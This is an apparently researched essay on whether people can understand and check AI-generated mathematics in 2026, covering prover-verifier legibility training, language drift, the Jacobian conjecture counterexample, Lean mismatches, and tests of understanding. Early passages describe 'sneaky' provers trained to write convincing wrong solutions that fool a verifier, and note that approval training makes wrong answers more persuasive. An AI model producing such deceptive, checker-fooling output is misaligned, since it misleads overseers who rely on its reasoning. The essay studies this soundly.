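Suppose four helpful solutions score 3, 2, 0 and −1, which average 1. If the first is correct, it earns 2. If the second is incorrect, it loses 1. The other two lose 1 each even if they are correct, because a correct solution is rewarded only if it is also convincing to the verifier.

By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those the model had written before either kind of training. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the other model. OpenAI reports that training with the game produced about half the improvement that training for correctness alone did.

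The size gap between prover and verifier also mattered. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable. One solution from that run, to a problem about the age of a girl's father, contained repeated promises to introduce useful notation and ended by giving his age as 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

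The sneaky solutions are convincing explanations that are wrong. In one, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds up the rooms, rounds up to whole gallons and splits the bill equally. But it gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. In a pilot, people got worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. However, the pilot had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

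In the same pilot, human judges did not clearly benefit when the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. More generally, training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether they could solve the next problem themselves. A legible solution in this sense is more like a certificate a person can check than an explanation that teaches. It still helps learners, who are unlikely to learn much from text they can't follow.

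### Whether readable reasoning has to cost accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. Their solver got 57.0 per cent of problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9 per cent, compared with only 22.3 per cent for their version of the original game. This suggests that readability need not reduce accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The rewriting model only had to preserve the solver's answer, so its text may not faithfully describe how the solver reached it.

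Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave weaker models the opening part of each chain and measured how often they could then reach the right answer. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of 12 on this measure. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, came first. A strong model can evidently write reasoning that weaker models can use, although people might find different chains helpful.

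Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that some cost is unavoidable. They define a model's language drift as

LD(*π*) = average over prompts of *D*(*P* ‖ *π*)

where *P* gives the probabilities of the reasoning and answers that people would write, *π* gives the model's probabilities, and *D* is the KL measure of how far apart they are. They prove that rewarding only correct answers sets no limit on this drift, while training on a fixed set of worked examples does. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can achieve.

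The second proof is less worrying than it sounds, because drift in this sense includes getting more answers right. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a model that reasons in exactly the same words answers it correctly 99 per cent of the time. The drift is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) ≈ 0.43

If the model improves to 99.99 per cent, the drift rises to about 1.34, although its reasoning reads exactly as before. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model writes the same mistaken reasoning as people but reaches the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. But correct reasoning in plain English would also count as drift if people rarely thought of it. The proof therefore doesn't show that a machine's best reasoning must be unreadable.

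Their experiments are more troubling for teaching, because drift appeared when models had to learn something they could not already do, and separate training runs developed different language habits. A model may therefore be hardest to read when it has just found something new, which is a good reason to have a separate model write the explanation.

### When the writing is too smooth

Prose that is easy to read can also hide the difficult part of an argument. Tao argues that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that routine steps and hard ones look equally easy. People usually leave signs of difficulty in the proofs they write. They may apologise for an awkward argument, take unusual care over one step or change the notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. AI tools can remove it along with the typing errors, and they often explain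 trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly.

Tao gives the example of a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

This is one very able reader's experience, and other readers may have given up. Thurston's difficult papers on foliations helped drive people out of that field. The valuable part seems to be knowing where the difficulty lies, and a smooth explanation can provide that if it identifies the hard step and the obvious approaches that fail there. An AI could write such notes about its own proof, but readers would have to check whether the notes were faithful, and a step that was hard for the machine may be easy for a person.

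Mathematicians can also no longer rely on bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics, because AI writes smoothly. Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and emphasised the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal". A proof checker can verify that a formal proof is correct, but not that the essay that comes with it explains the right step.

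### Illusions of understanding in science

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists might think they understand something deeply because an AI tool predicts it well. They might believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They might also treat the tools as objective, even though the tools reflect the views of the people who built them and supplied the data. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that a shallow explanation can seem deep when it comes from a trusted source.

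*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) responds to the general charge that scientists have such illusions. Most things have many causes, so every scientific explanation is incomplete. Scientists who accept this treat their explanations as provisional and look for evidence against them. Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers commit to their predictions and methods before collecting data, and formal models, in which they state their assumptions exactly.

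Heck's advice works best when the scientists derive the predictions themselves. If an AI supplies a prediction and an experiment confirms it, the result supports the AI's model but doesn't show that any scientist understands why the model works. Preregistration also can't reveal a hypothesis that nobody considered, so it does little to address Messeri and Crockett's concern about narrower research.

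### Signs and checks

Readers should be suspicious of an explanation if every step looks equally easy, if the routine parts take up most of the space, or if they can say what the result is useful for but not why it holds. They can also ask the AI, in a new conversation, for the best case for a different answer. If that case is just as convincing and they can't find what is wrong with it, they should not put much weight on having found the original convincing.

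An examiner can use four quick checks to find out whether someone has learned from an explanation. Suppose an AI has explained why most people who test positive for a rare disease don't have it. One person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false alarms, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease.

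| Check | What to ask | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a new case | What if one person in ten has the disease? | About 69 per cent, because 1,000 people would produce 100 true positives and 45 false alarms |
| Find a planted error | "The test clears 95 per cent of healthy people, so a positive result is 95 per cent reliable." What is wrong? | The claim ignores how many healthy people take the test for each person with the disease |
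| Explain it to a third person | Can you teach a friend to work out a case with different numbers? | The friend gets the new case right and can say why |
| Say where the argument would break | When would 2 per cent be the wrong figure? | When the patient has symptoms, for example, because the disease is then more likely before the test |

Someone who remembers only that most positive results are false alarms will get the one-in-ten case wrong.

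For the planted-error check, the examiner should mix flawed explanations with sound ones and ask the learner to point to each mistake. Otherwise a suspicious learner can do well by rejecting everything. Someone who rejects four of five flawed explanations but also three of five sound ones has done little better than guessing. The error should also concern the main idea. A learner with a calculator can find the mistake in the paint problem without understanding why the flatmates have to round up.

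Tao proposes a demanding version of the third check for mathematicians. He thinks they shouldn't publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. A speaker can rehearse a talk that an AI wrote, so the questions afterwards test understanding better than the talk does. The listeners should also try a new problem, because they can overestimate their own understanding.

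Learners should do all of this without the AI. If there is time for only one check, the new case is usually best, because it takes a minute and the examiner can prepare the answer in advance.

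## A worked case: the AI proofs of 2026 and the effort to understand them

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 trying to understand correct results that AI systems had found. They understood some within days and have barely begun to understand others. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the easiest case to follow, because readers can check it by hand and then see how much an explanation adds.

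### A map that anyone can check

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Someone given the result (*u*, *v*) can recover the original numbers, since *y* = *v* and *x* = *u* − *v*². The map that undoes this one is therefore also polynomial.

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it magnifies a small region around a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map can be undone near that point. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial map whose determinant is never zero has the same determinant everywhere. The conjecture was that every such map can be undone as a whole by another polynomial map. With one variable this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

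Levent Alpöge announced on 20 July 2026 that the conjecture is false for three variables. The announcement was a casual post on X, which Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its title. Alpöge had found the map with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map *F* sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a list of three numbers:

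- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

When *x* and *y* are both zero, the first number is *z* and the others are zero, so (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The three numbers are

- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
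- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), *x* and *y* have changed sign but *xy* has not. The first number is the same as before, and the other two are still zero because only their signs change. Three different points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo *F*. Its determinant is −2 everywhere. That takes longer to confirm by hand, but a computer algebra program can do it immediately. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also reports an independent verification of the map in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

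Anyone could therefore be sure within minutes that the conjecture was false, without having any idea why such a map exists. It looks like an extraordinary coincidence. *F* has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree 18, and a polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. All but one of these had to be zero, although three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao makes this comparison in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he posted on his blog, What's new, the day after Alpöge's announcement. (The post gives 1,299 conditions, apparently a slip for 1,329, and counts the coefficients of only one of the three polynomials.)

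### Where the map comes from

Digestion is Tao's word for the work by which people come to understand a correct proof and fit it into what they know. A geometric explanation of the map was already circulating, and Tao rewrote it using little algebraic geometry and as few apparent miracles as possible. In this account, the map is multiplication in disguise. Take a linear polynomial *L* and a quadratic polynomial *Q* in two variables, *s* and *t*:

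*L* = *as* + *bt*, *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*²

Their product is a cubic:

*LQ* = *ac* *s*³ + (*ad* + *bc*) *s*²*t* + (*ae* + *bd*) *st*² + *be* *t*³

Multiplication turns the five coefficients of *L* and *Q* into the four coefficients of the cubic. A typical cubic doesn't determine which *L* and *Q* it came from, because it is a product of three linear factors and any of them could have been *L*. But multiplication can be undone near a particular pair, as long as *L* and *Q* have no root in common, because a slight change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly and we can still tell which one belonged to *L*.

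There is one complication, which is that doubling *L* and halving *Q* gives the same product. Tao removes this freedom by requiring

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1

The left-hand side, called the resultant, is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root, so the requirement also rules out shared roots. It leaves four dimensions, and Tao gets down to three by fixing one coefficient of the cubic:

*ad* + *bc* = 1

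The pairs (*L*, *Q*) that satisfy both equations form a three-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space. To get a counterexample, Tao needed this surface to be ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates, and it is. If *a* is fixed and nonzero, *b* and *c* can be anything, and the equations determine *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1. Dividing one by the other gives *b* = 1, so *c* = 1 as well, and *d* and *e* can be anything. Each value of *a* therefore gives a plane of solutions, and Tao found polynomial coordinates that cover all these planes at once.

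In Alpöge's notation, *a* is *x* and *b* is 1 + *xy*, which explains why 1 + *xy* keeps appearing in the map. The three outputs are *be*, 2(*ae* + *bd*) and 2*ac*, so apart from the factors of 2 they are the coefficients of the cubic that Tao did not fix. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic *s*²*t* − *t*³/4, which equals *t*(*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2). The three points in the check are the three ways to choose *L*:

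| Point | *L* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | *t* | (*s* − *t*/2)(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − *t*/2 | *t*(*s* + *t*/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(*s* + *t*/2) | −*t*(*s* − *t*/2) |

A reader who has followed this can repeat the check, apply the method to other cubics, and predict where it fails. Starting from *t*(*s* − *t*)(*s* + *t*), for example, the method produces (0, 0, −1), (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26), which all go to (−1, 0, 0). It fails for *s*²*t*, which has a repeated factor. Choosing *L* = *s* would leave *Q* = *st*, which shares a root with *L*, so only *L* = *t* is allowed and only one point goes to (0, 0, 0).

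The calculation shows that the surface is ordinary space but gives little idea why, and Tao doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. Fixing a different combination of the cubic's coefficients gives one of three types of surface, and only one type turns out to be ordinary space.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the map, but left explaining its coefficients as an open problem. In Tao's account, the coefficients follow from the multiplication and his choice of coordinates.

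Tao writes that he discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several of the calculations. The chatbot seems to have been useful, although Tao doesn't say in the post whether any of the ideas came from it. The post is also not a record of how Claude found the map, and Claude may have reached it by a quite different route. The two-variable case is still open, and the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that he spent a month discussing it with chatbots.

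### Five stages from proof to settled theory

In his August essay, Tao argues that mathematicians have traditionally talked as if solving problems were the whole job, although a solution has to go through several more stages before it is much use to anyone. He describes five:

| Stage | What has to happen | Where it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone or something finds a proof | AI has sped this stage up greatly |
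| Verification | People or proof checkers confirm it | AI proofs can arrive faster than anyone checks them |
| Exposition | Someone writes a clear account | AI text often lacks an overview or fails to relate the result to earlier work |
| Digestion and acceptance | Other mathematicians absorb the result and use it | Referees are volunteers and get little credit |
| Settled theory | The result gets its best proof and enters the textbooks | This needs broad agreement and is the slowest stage |

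Part of the backlog existed before the biggest results arrived. Tao mentions that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of these, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to judge.

AI systems can sometimes write acceptable proofs, though. In the First Proof test, experts graded four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems for correctness and exposition. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten, and computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. So poor exposition isn't inevitable, but ten problems chosen and refereed by experts are much less work to review than hundreds of results released together.

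Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and the least suited to optimisation by AI. Many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully absorbed a theory. Today's AI systems also learned mathematics from settled theories, so neglecting the last stage could eventually slow down the first.

One AI result has already moved some way towards that stage. In 1946 Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, then published a short version of the proof that they had verified. Their version is somewhat simpler and more general than the model's, and they trace its crucial ideas to earlier work by people. According to He, the model had borrowed methods from a neighbouring part of number theory that specialists in such problems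 didn't normally use. One of the nine, Will Sawin, later found a better proof. Experts in the right combination of fields could evidently understand the model's proof.

### A text and a certificate that don't match

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can develop infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described the progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that their work built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Experts trying to understand the new results therefore had some human mathematics to start from.

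Both teams relied on Lean. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean verification hadn't finished. OpenAI released a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean version that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean version does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

They distinguish two tasks. One is to produce any proof of the theorem that Lean accepts. The other is to translate a written proof faithfully, so that each written step corresponds to a formal one. An AI can succeed at the first task without attempting the second. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that

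*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the true value is 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. The statement was true and the Lean proof was correct, but the written proof was still wrong.

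They found less drastic mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One concerns a lemma about a function *F* on a two-dimensional surface and the solution *φ* of an equation with *F* on one side. According to the paper, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* is enough to control the first *m* derivatives of *φ*. The closest Lean result requires *m* + 5.

The paper's figure comes from splitting *F* into waves of different frequencies. Solving the equation can magnify a wave by an amount proportional to its frequency *r*, which uses up one derivative. The other three leave each wave with a contribution of at most about 1/*r*³. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like

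Σ *r* × 1/*r*³ = Σ 1/*r*²

which is finite. The Lean proof uses a contribution of 1/*r*⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative and proves a weaker lemma. This particular difference may not matter much, since *F* is smooth and has as many derivatives as anyone wants. But it shows that the Lean version isn't a translation of the written argument.

In a second example, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both result and method. The paper bounds a quantity related to pressure in terms of one measure of the flow. The Lean bound also involves another measure, and neither bound can easily be converted into the other.

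Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other written proof, though they accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper contains an error. People learn from the paper, so if a step in it seems wrong, they can't dismiss the worry just because Lean accepted a proof of the theorem.

They also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general, because a program would have to resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This result covers all possible texts, and a person can still check a particular one. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in that lemma, it found the missing derivative in less than four minutes. A developer could therefore publish a list that matches each written lemma to its formal counterpart and shows where the two differ. People would have to check the list, but it would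 save them a lot of searching.

Formal proofs can also take an unexpected route through well-understood mathematics. Claude reportedly completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, of about 14 million lines, in eleven days. Kevin Buzzard's team had been working on the same project, but the team still has work to do because Claude took a somewhat different path through the literature.

### Reading the Unique Games proof

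On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given, and nobody had fully verified the proofs at the time. Only some of the proofs came with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of them yet.

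One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed list of values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is hard in general to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. If so, then for many practical optimisation problems it is also hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give.

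The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for years. She read the paper that night and sent him messages about it, which he published. She thought it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work with no explanation of why that work applied, even though known results seemed to show that it couldn't, and many of the citations were irrelevant.

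The proof depends on a test built from a new kind of code, a way of representing information with redundancy. A reader of such a proof needs to know how often the test accepts when it should and how often it accepts when it shouldn't. Moshkovitz couldn't find these stated clearly together, so she asked OpenAI's Astra for reasonable statements of both. It combined claims from all over the paper to produce them.

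This help was valuable, and a fixed text can't give it. Moshkovitz knew which two facts to ask for because she had spent years on the problem. Someone without her background might not have known what was missing. She still found the code bizarre and the construction alien. She suspected that a proof using a more natural code might also exist, and thought people had a lot to learn from the new proof. After a few hours of reading, she had a good idea of what was unfamiliar about it, which is much less than being able to explain why it works.

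Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that his co-blogger Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. Gasarch asks why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Fortnow thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model does. This is an experienced reader's opinion, and nobody seems to have tested whether people learn more from Claude's version. Rewriting can also introduce errors. OpenAI's certificate doesn't necessarily match the company's own paper, and it gives even less assurance about a later version written by another company's model.

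In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow gives an example of why checking and clear writing may not be enough. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof, building on one by Alexander Razborov.

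Finding a new proof may sometimes be easier than understanding an AI's. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes having an AI-generated proof of a problem they had failed to solve when they were younger. After repeatedly questioning AI about the proof, they suspected it was correct, but decided that proving the result themselves would be easier than working out the AI's argument. Knowing which way the answer would go helped, so the AI proof had some use even though they didn't learn its method.

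### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People made much faster progress with another result from October. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables can all be met at once. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have the value stated for it. With *n* variables, trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that for some number *c* above zero, every method needs about 2^(*cn*) steps, so no method can do fundamentally better.

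On 26 October OpenAI announced a method that refutes this. As Fortnow sets out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), apart from a much smaller factor it takes

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

steps, where *O* allows for a constant multiple. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. The fall is very slow. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 1.05 for a thousand variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, more than any computer could store.

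Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), within a day. The paper says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and that Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Within two days, by 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Fortnow praises them for aiming for simplicity instead of the best possible speed, and recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the result. A slower method is enough to refute the hypothesis, so they could leave out whatever only made it faster. Bernardo Subercaseaux had already built on the result by noticing a consequence for a broader class of computations.

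An even more accessible proof appeared a month later. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as elementary and self-contained. Mazor and Pass say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and try out constructions, but that the main ideas behind these are their own. This is one of the better signs so far that AI can help people understand an AI discovery, because writing a new proof takes more understanding than following an existing one. But it doesn't show what they could do unaided, since they also used ChatGPT to formalise ideas and help with the writing. They were also experts, who might have managed without it.

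The result was also reaching people outside the field. Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026), following an earlier post on what the hypothesis means for puzzles.

Studying the method also showed that it is no faster than exhaustive search on any problem that would fit in a computer's memory, which isn't obvious from the theorem or the Lean check. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to work out that the version with the stated speed tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention this. The hypothesis is still false, because it concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, but someone who had read only the headline might expect faster software.

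Fortnow explains other limits. The method gives no better algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because converting it into 3-SAT creates far too many extra variables. Researchers had also used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, but their conclusions may still be true. Being able to explain such limits is one of the better tests of whether someone understands a result.

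It probably helped that the hypothesis has a short statement, that many experts had worked with it for years, that there was a much simpler proof to find, and that the result arrived almost alone, three weeks after the 372 others. The Unique Games proof had neither of the last two advantages on the night Moshkovitz read it, and the Riemann proof, with its 17 million lines of Lean, is far more difficult.

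### Who should do the explaining

Mathematicians had begun setting rules before most of these results appeared. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026 and backed by the International Mathematical Union, contains 23 recommendations. Tao quotes several for individual mathematicians, including disclosing their use of AI, making their work easier to review by giving precise references and formal proofs where feasible, trying to credit the sources of ideas, and keeping credit and responsibility with people.

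These rules make a proof easier to examine but don't require anyone to explain it. Tao's rule that people should be able to give an expert talk on whatever they publish goes further. It makes whoever releases a proof responsible for explaining it, which seems fair, because they chose to release it and know things outsiders don't, such as what the system tried first. Tao complains that people can learn little about how current AI tools solve problems, especially when companies keep the details secret.

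OpenAI has instead published first and supported other people's efforts to understand the results. Aaronson reports that the company released the October results on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Gasarch reports that OpenAI then promised $5 million for a Simons Foundation initiative to help mathematicians examine, understand and build on AI results. Spread over the 372 problems alone, that comes to about $13,400 each. For the Exponential Time result, OpenAI also arranged to work with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, among the people best placed to study it.

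The Exponential Time case is a good argument for publishing early. If OpenAI had waited until its own staff could give an expert-level talk, O'Donnell and Kintali would have had to wait too, and outsiders turned out to be very good at explaining the result. But the October release shows why results shouldn't all be published at once. Only a few mathematicians know any one problem well, and those few now have to compete for attention and decide what to read first. This is true even though there are plenty of mathematicians overall. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the number doing academic research in the United States at about 8,000, or more than 20 for each of the 372 problems.

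Fortnow is less worried about bad writing. He says people's first proofs are often messy too, and that he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones even after hearing their authors speak. Others later found better versions, and readers who get stuck can now ask an AI for help. He also cites the computer scientist Noam Nisan's view that a badly written proof leads to better understanding because readers have to work out the details themselves. Fortnow doesn't accept this as an excuse for bad writing. Nisan's view also assumes that readers have time to work out the details, which is harder to justify when hundreds of papers require it. Gasarch expects people to read the proofs, repair any that need it and write enlightening accounts, but he says repeatedly that this will take time.

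The profession's rewards don't encourage the work of understanding proofs. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. Rushing was reasonable, because the profession honours whoever is first. Tao wants mathematicians to get less credit for finding proofs and more for exposition, refereeing and fitting results into settled theory.

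Braverman thinks that mathematicians have to decide for themselves what deserves credit. Solving a hard problem was a convenient measure of value when proofs were scarce, but it no longer is now that machines can produce many of them. Some mathematicians care most about understanding, and others about competition, enjoyment or applications. Someone who mainly wants applications may be satisfied with many unexplained theorems. But Braverman argues that society needs plenty of mathematically trained people to keep control of systems that do most of its thinking. This gives people outside mathematics a reason to care whether anyone learns from these proofs.

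In a fair division of the work, companies would provide what only they can easily provide. They could publish the failed approaches, the model's best attempt at an overview, and a list of differences between the text and its formal version. They could also release results in batches small enough for specialists to handle. Experts would still have to judge whether the explanation is right and whether other people can use it, and they should be paid and credited for doing so.

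It would help if readers could see which proofs still need this work. Hexagon, the preprint server that carries Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, labels the paper's text as mostly AI-generated, and a second label lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

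## Judging whether a result can be explained to people at all

Paying experts to study and explain a machine's result makes sense only if the result has an explanation that a person could learn, and nothing guarantees that it does. Logicians have known since the 1930s that some short, true statements have only enormous proofs. It is much less clear whether the results machines actually find are like this.

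### Short statements with enormous proofs

In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced the speed-up theorem. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving things. For any rule *f* that computes one number from another, such as *f*(*k*) = 10^*k*, and however fast it grows, infinitely many statements have a proof of some length *k* in a suitable stronger system, while their shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than *f*(*k*).

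For a simple illustration, let *S* be a consistent system that can do ordinary arithmetic, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Let *G* be this sentence:

"This sentence has no proof in *S* with fewer than 10^100 symbols."

Let *S* be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let *G* be the sentence "*G* has no proof in *S* with fewer than 10^100 symbols." Gödel showed how to write such sentences as statements about whole numbers. If *S* contained a proof of *G* that short, *G* would be false, and *S* could prove that by checking the proof. *S* would then prove both *G* and its opposite, which a consistent system can't do, so there is no such proof and *G* is true. *S* can prove *G* too, for example by going through every text with fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirming that none is a proof of *G*. But any proof of *G* in *S* needs at least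 10^100 symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. In a stronger system, which adds the assumption that *S* is consistent, the argument in this paragraph becomes a short proof of *G*.

Readers who followed that argument know why *G* is true, although they could never read a proof of it in *S*. So a result can still have an explanation short enough for people to follow, even if all its proofs in one system are enormous. This is possible because people can adopt a new assumption from outside that system if they have good reason to believe it.

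But the stronger system also has hard statements, and so does every system after it. No program can compute a general limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. If one could, a computer could check whether any statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement. So whichever system we use, some short theorems will have only proofs that are too long for people.

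The speed-up theorem doesn't show that these include the theorems people care about. Simple examples like *G* are about proofs themselves, although Harvey Friedman later found more natural ones about trees. A machine also has to write its proof down, so it will never produce one with 10^100 symbols. In practice, the worry is proofs that a machine can write but a person can't read, and the theorem doesn't show how common those are.

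People can also shorten proofs without assuming anything new, by introducing lemmas and definitions. Suppose one lemma takes ten lines to prove. The proof of the next lemma uses it twice, for different numbers, which takes one line each time, and adds a concluding line. Each later proof uses the lemma before it in the same way. Thirty such lemmas take 10 + 29 × 3 = 97 lines. Writing out every use in full would take 11 × 2²⁹ − 1 lines, or about 5.9 billion. Lemmas can't give *G* a short proof in *S*, because proofs in *S* may already use any lemma that *S* can prove. But a machine's proof may be long only because the machine didn't find the right lemmas.

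In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) calls one of his best theorems "shockingly easy to prove" once the definitions are right. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework to state it in. He never wrote out the background, which would have taken hundreds of pages of routine detail. Yet one of his definitions helped him solve a well-known problem, and other people used his framework in a 700-page book. Most of the value was in a few definitions, so page count would have been a poor measure of it.

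### Seventeen million lines

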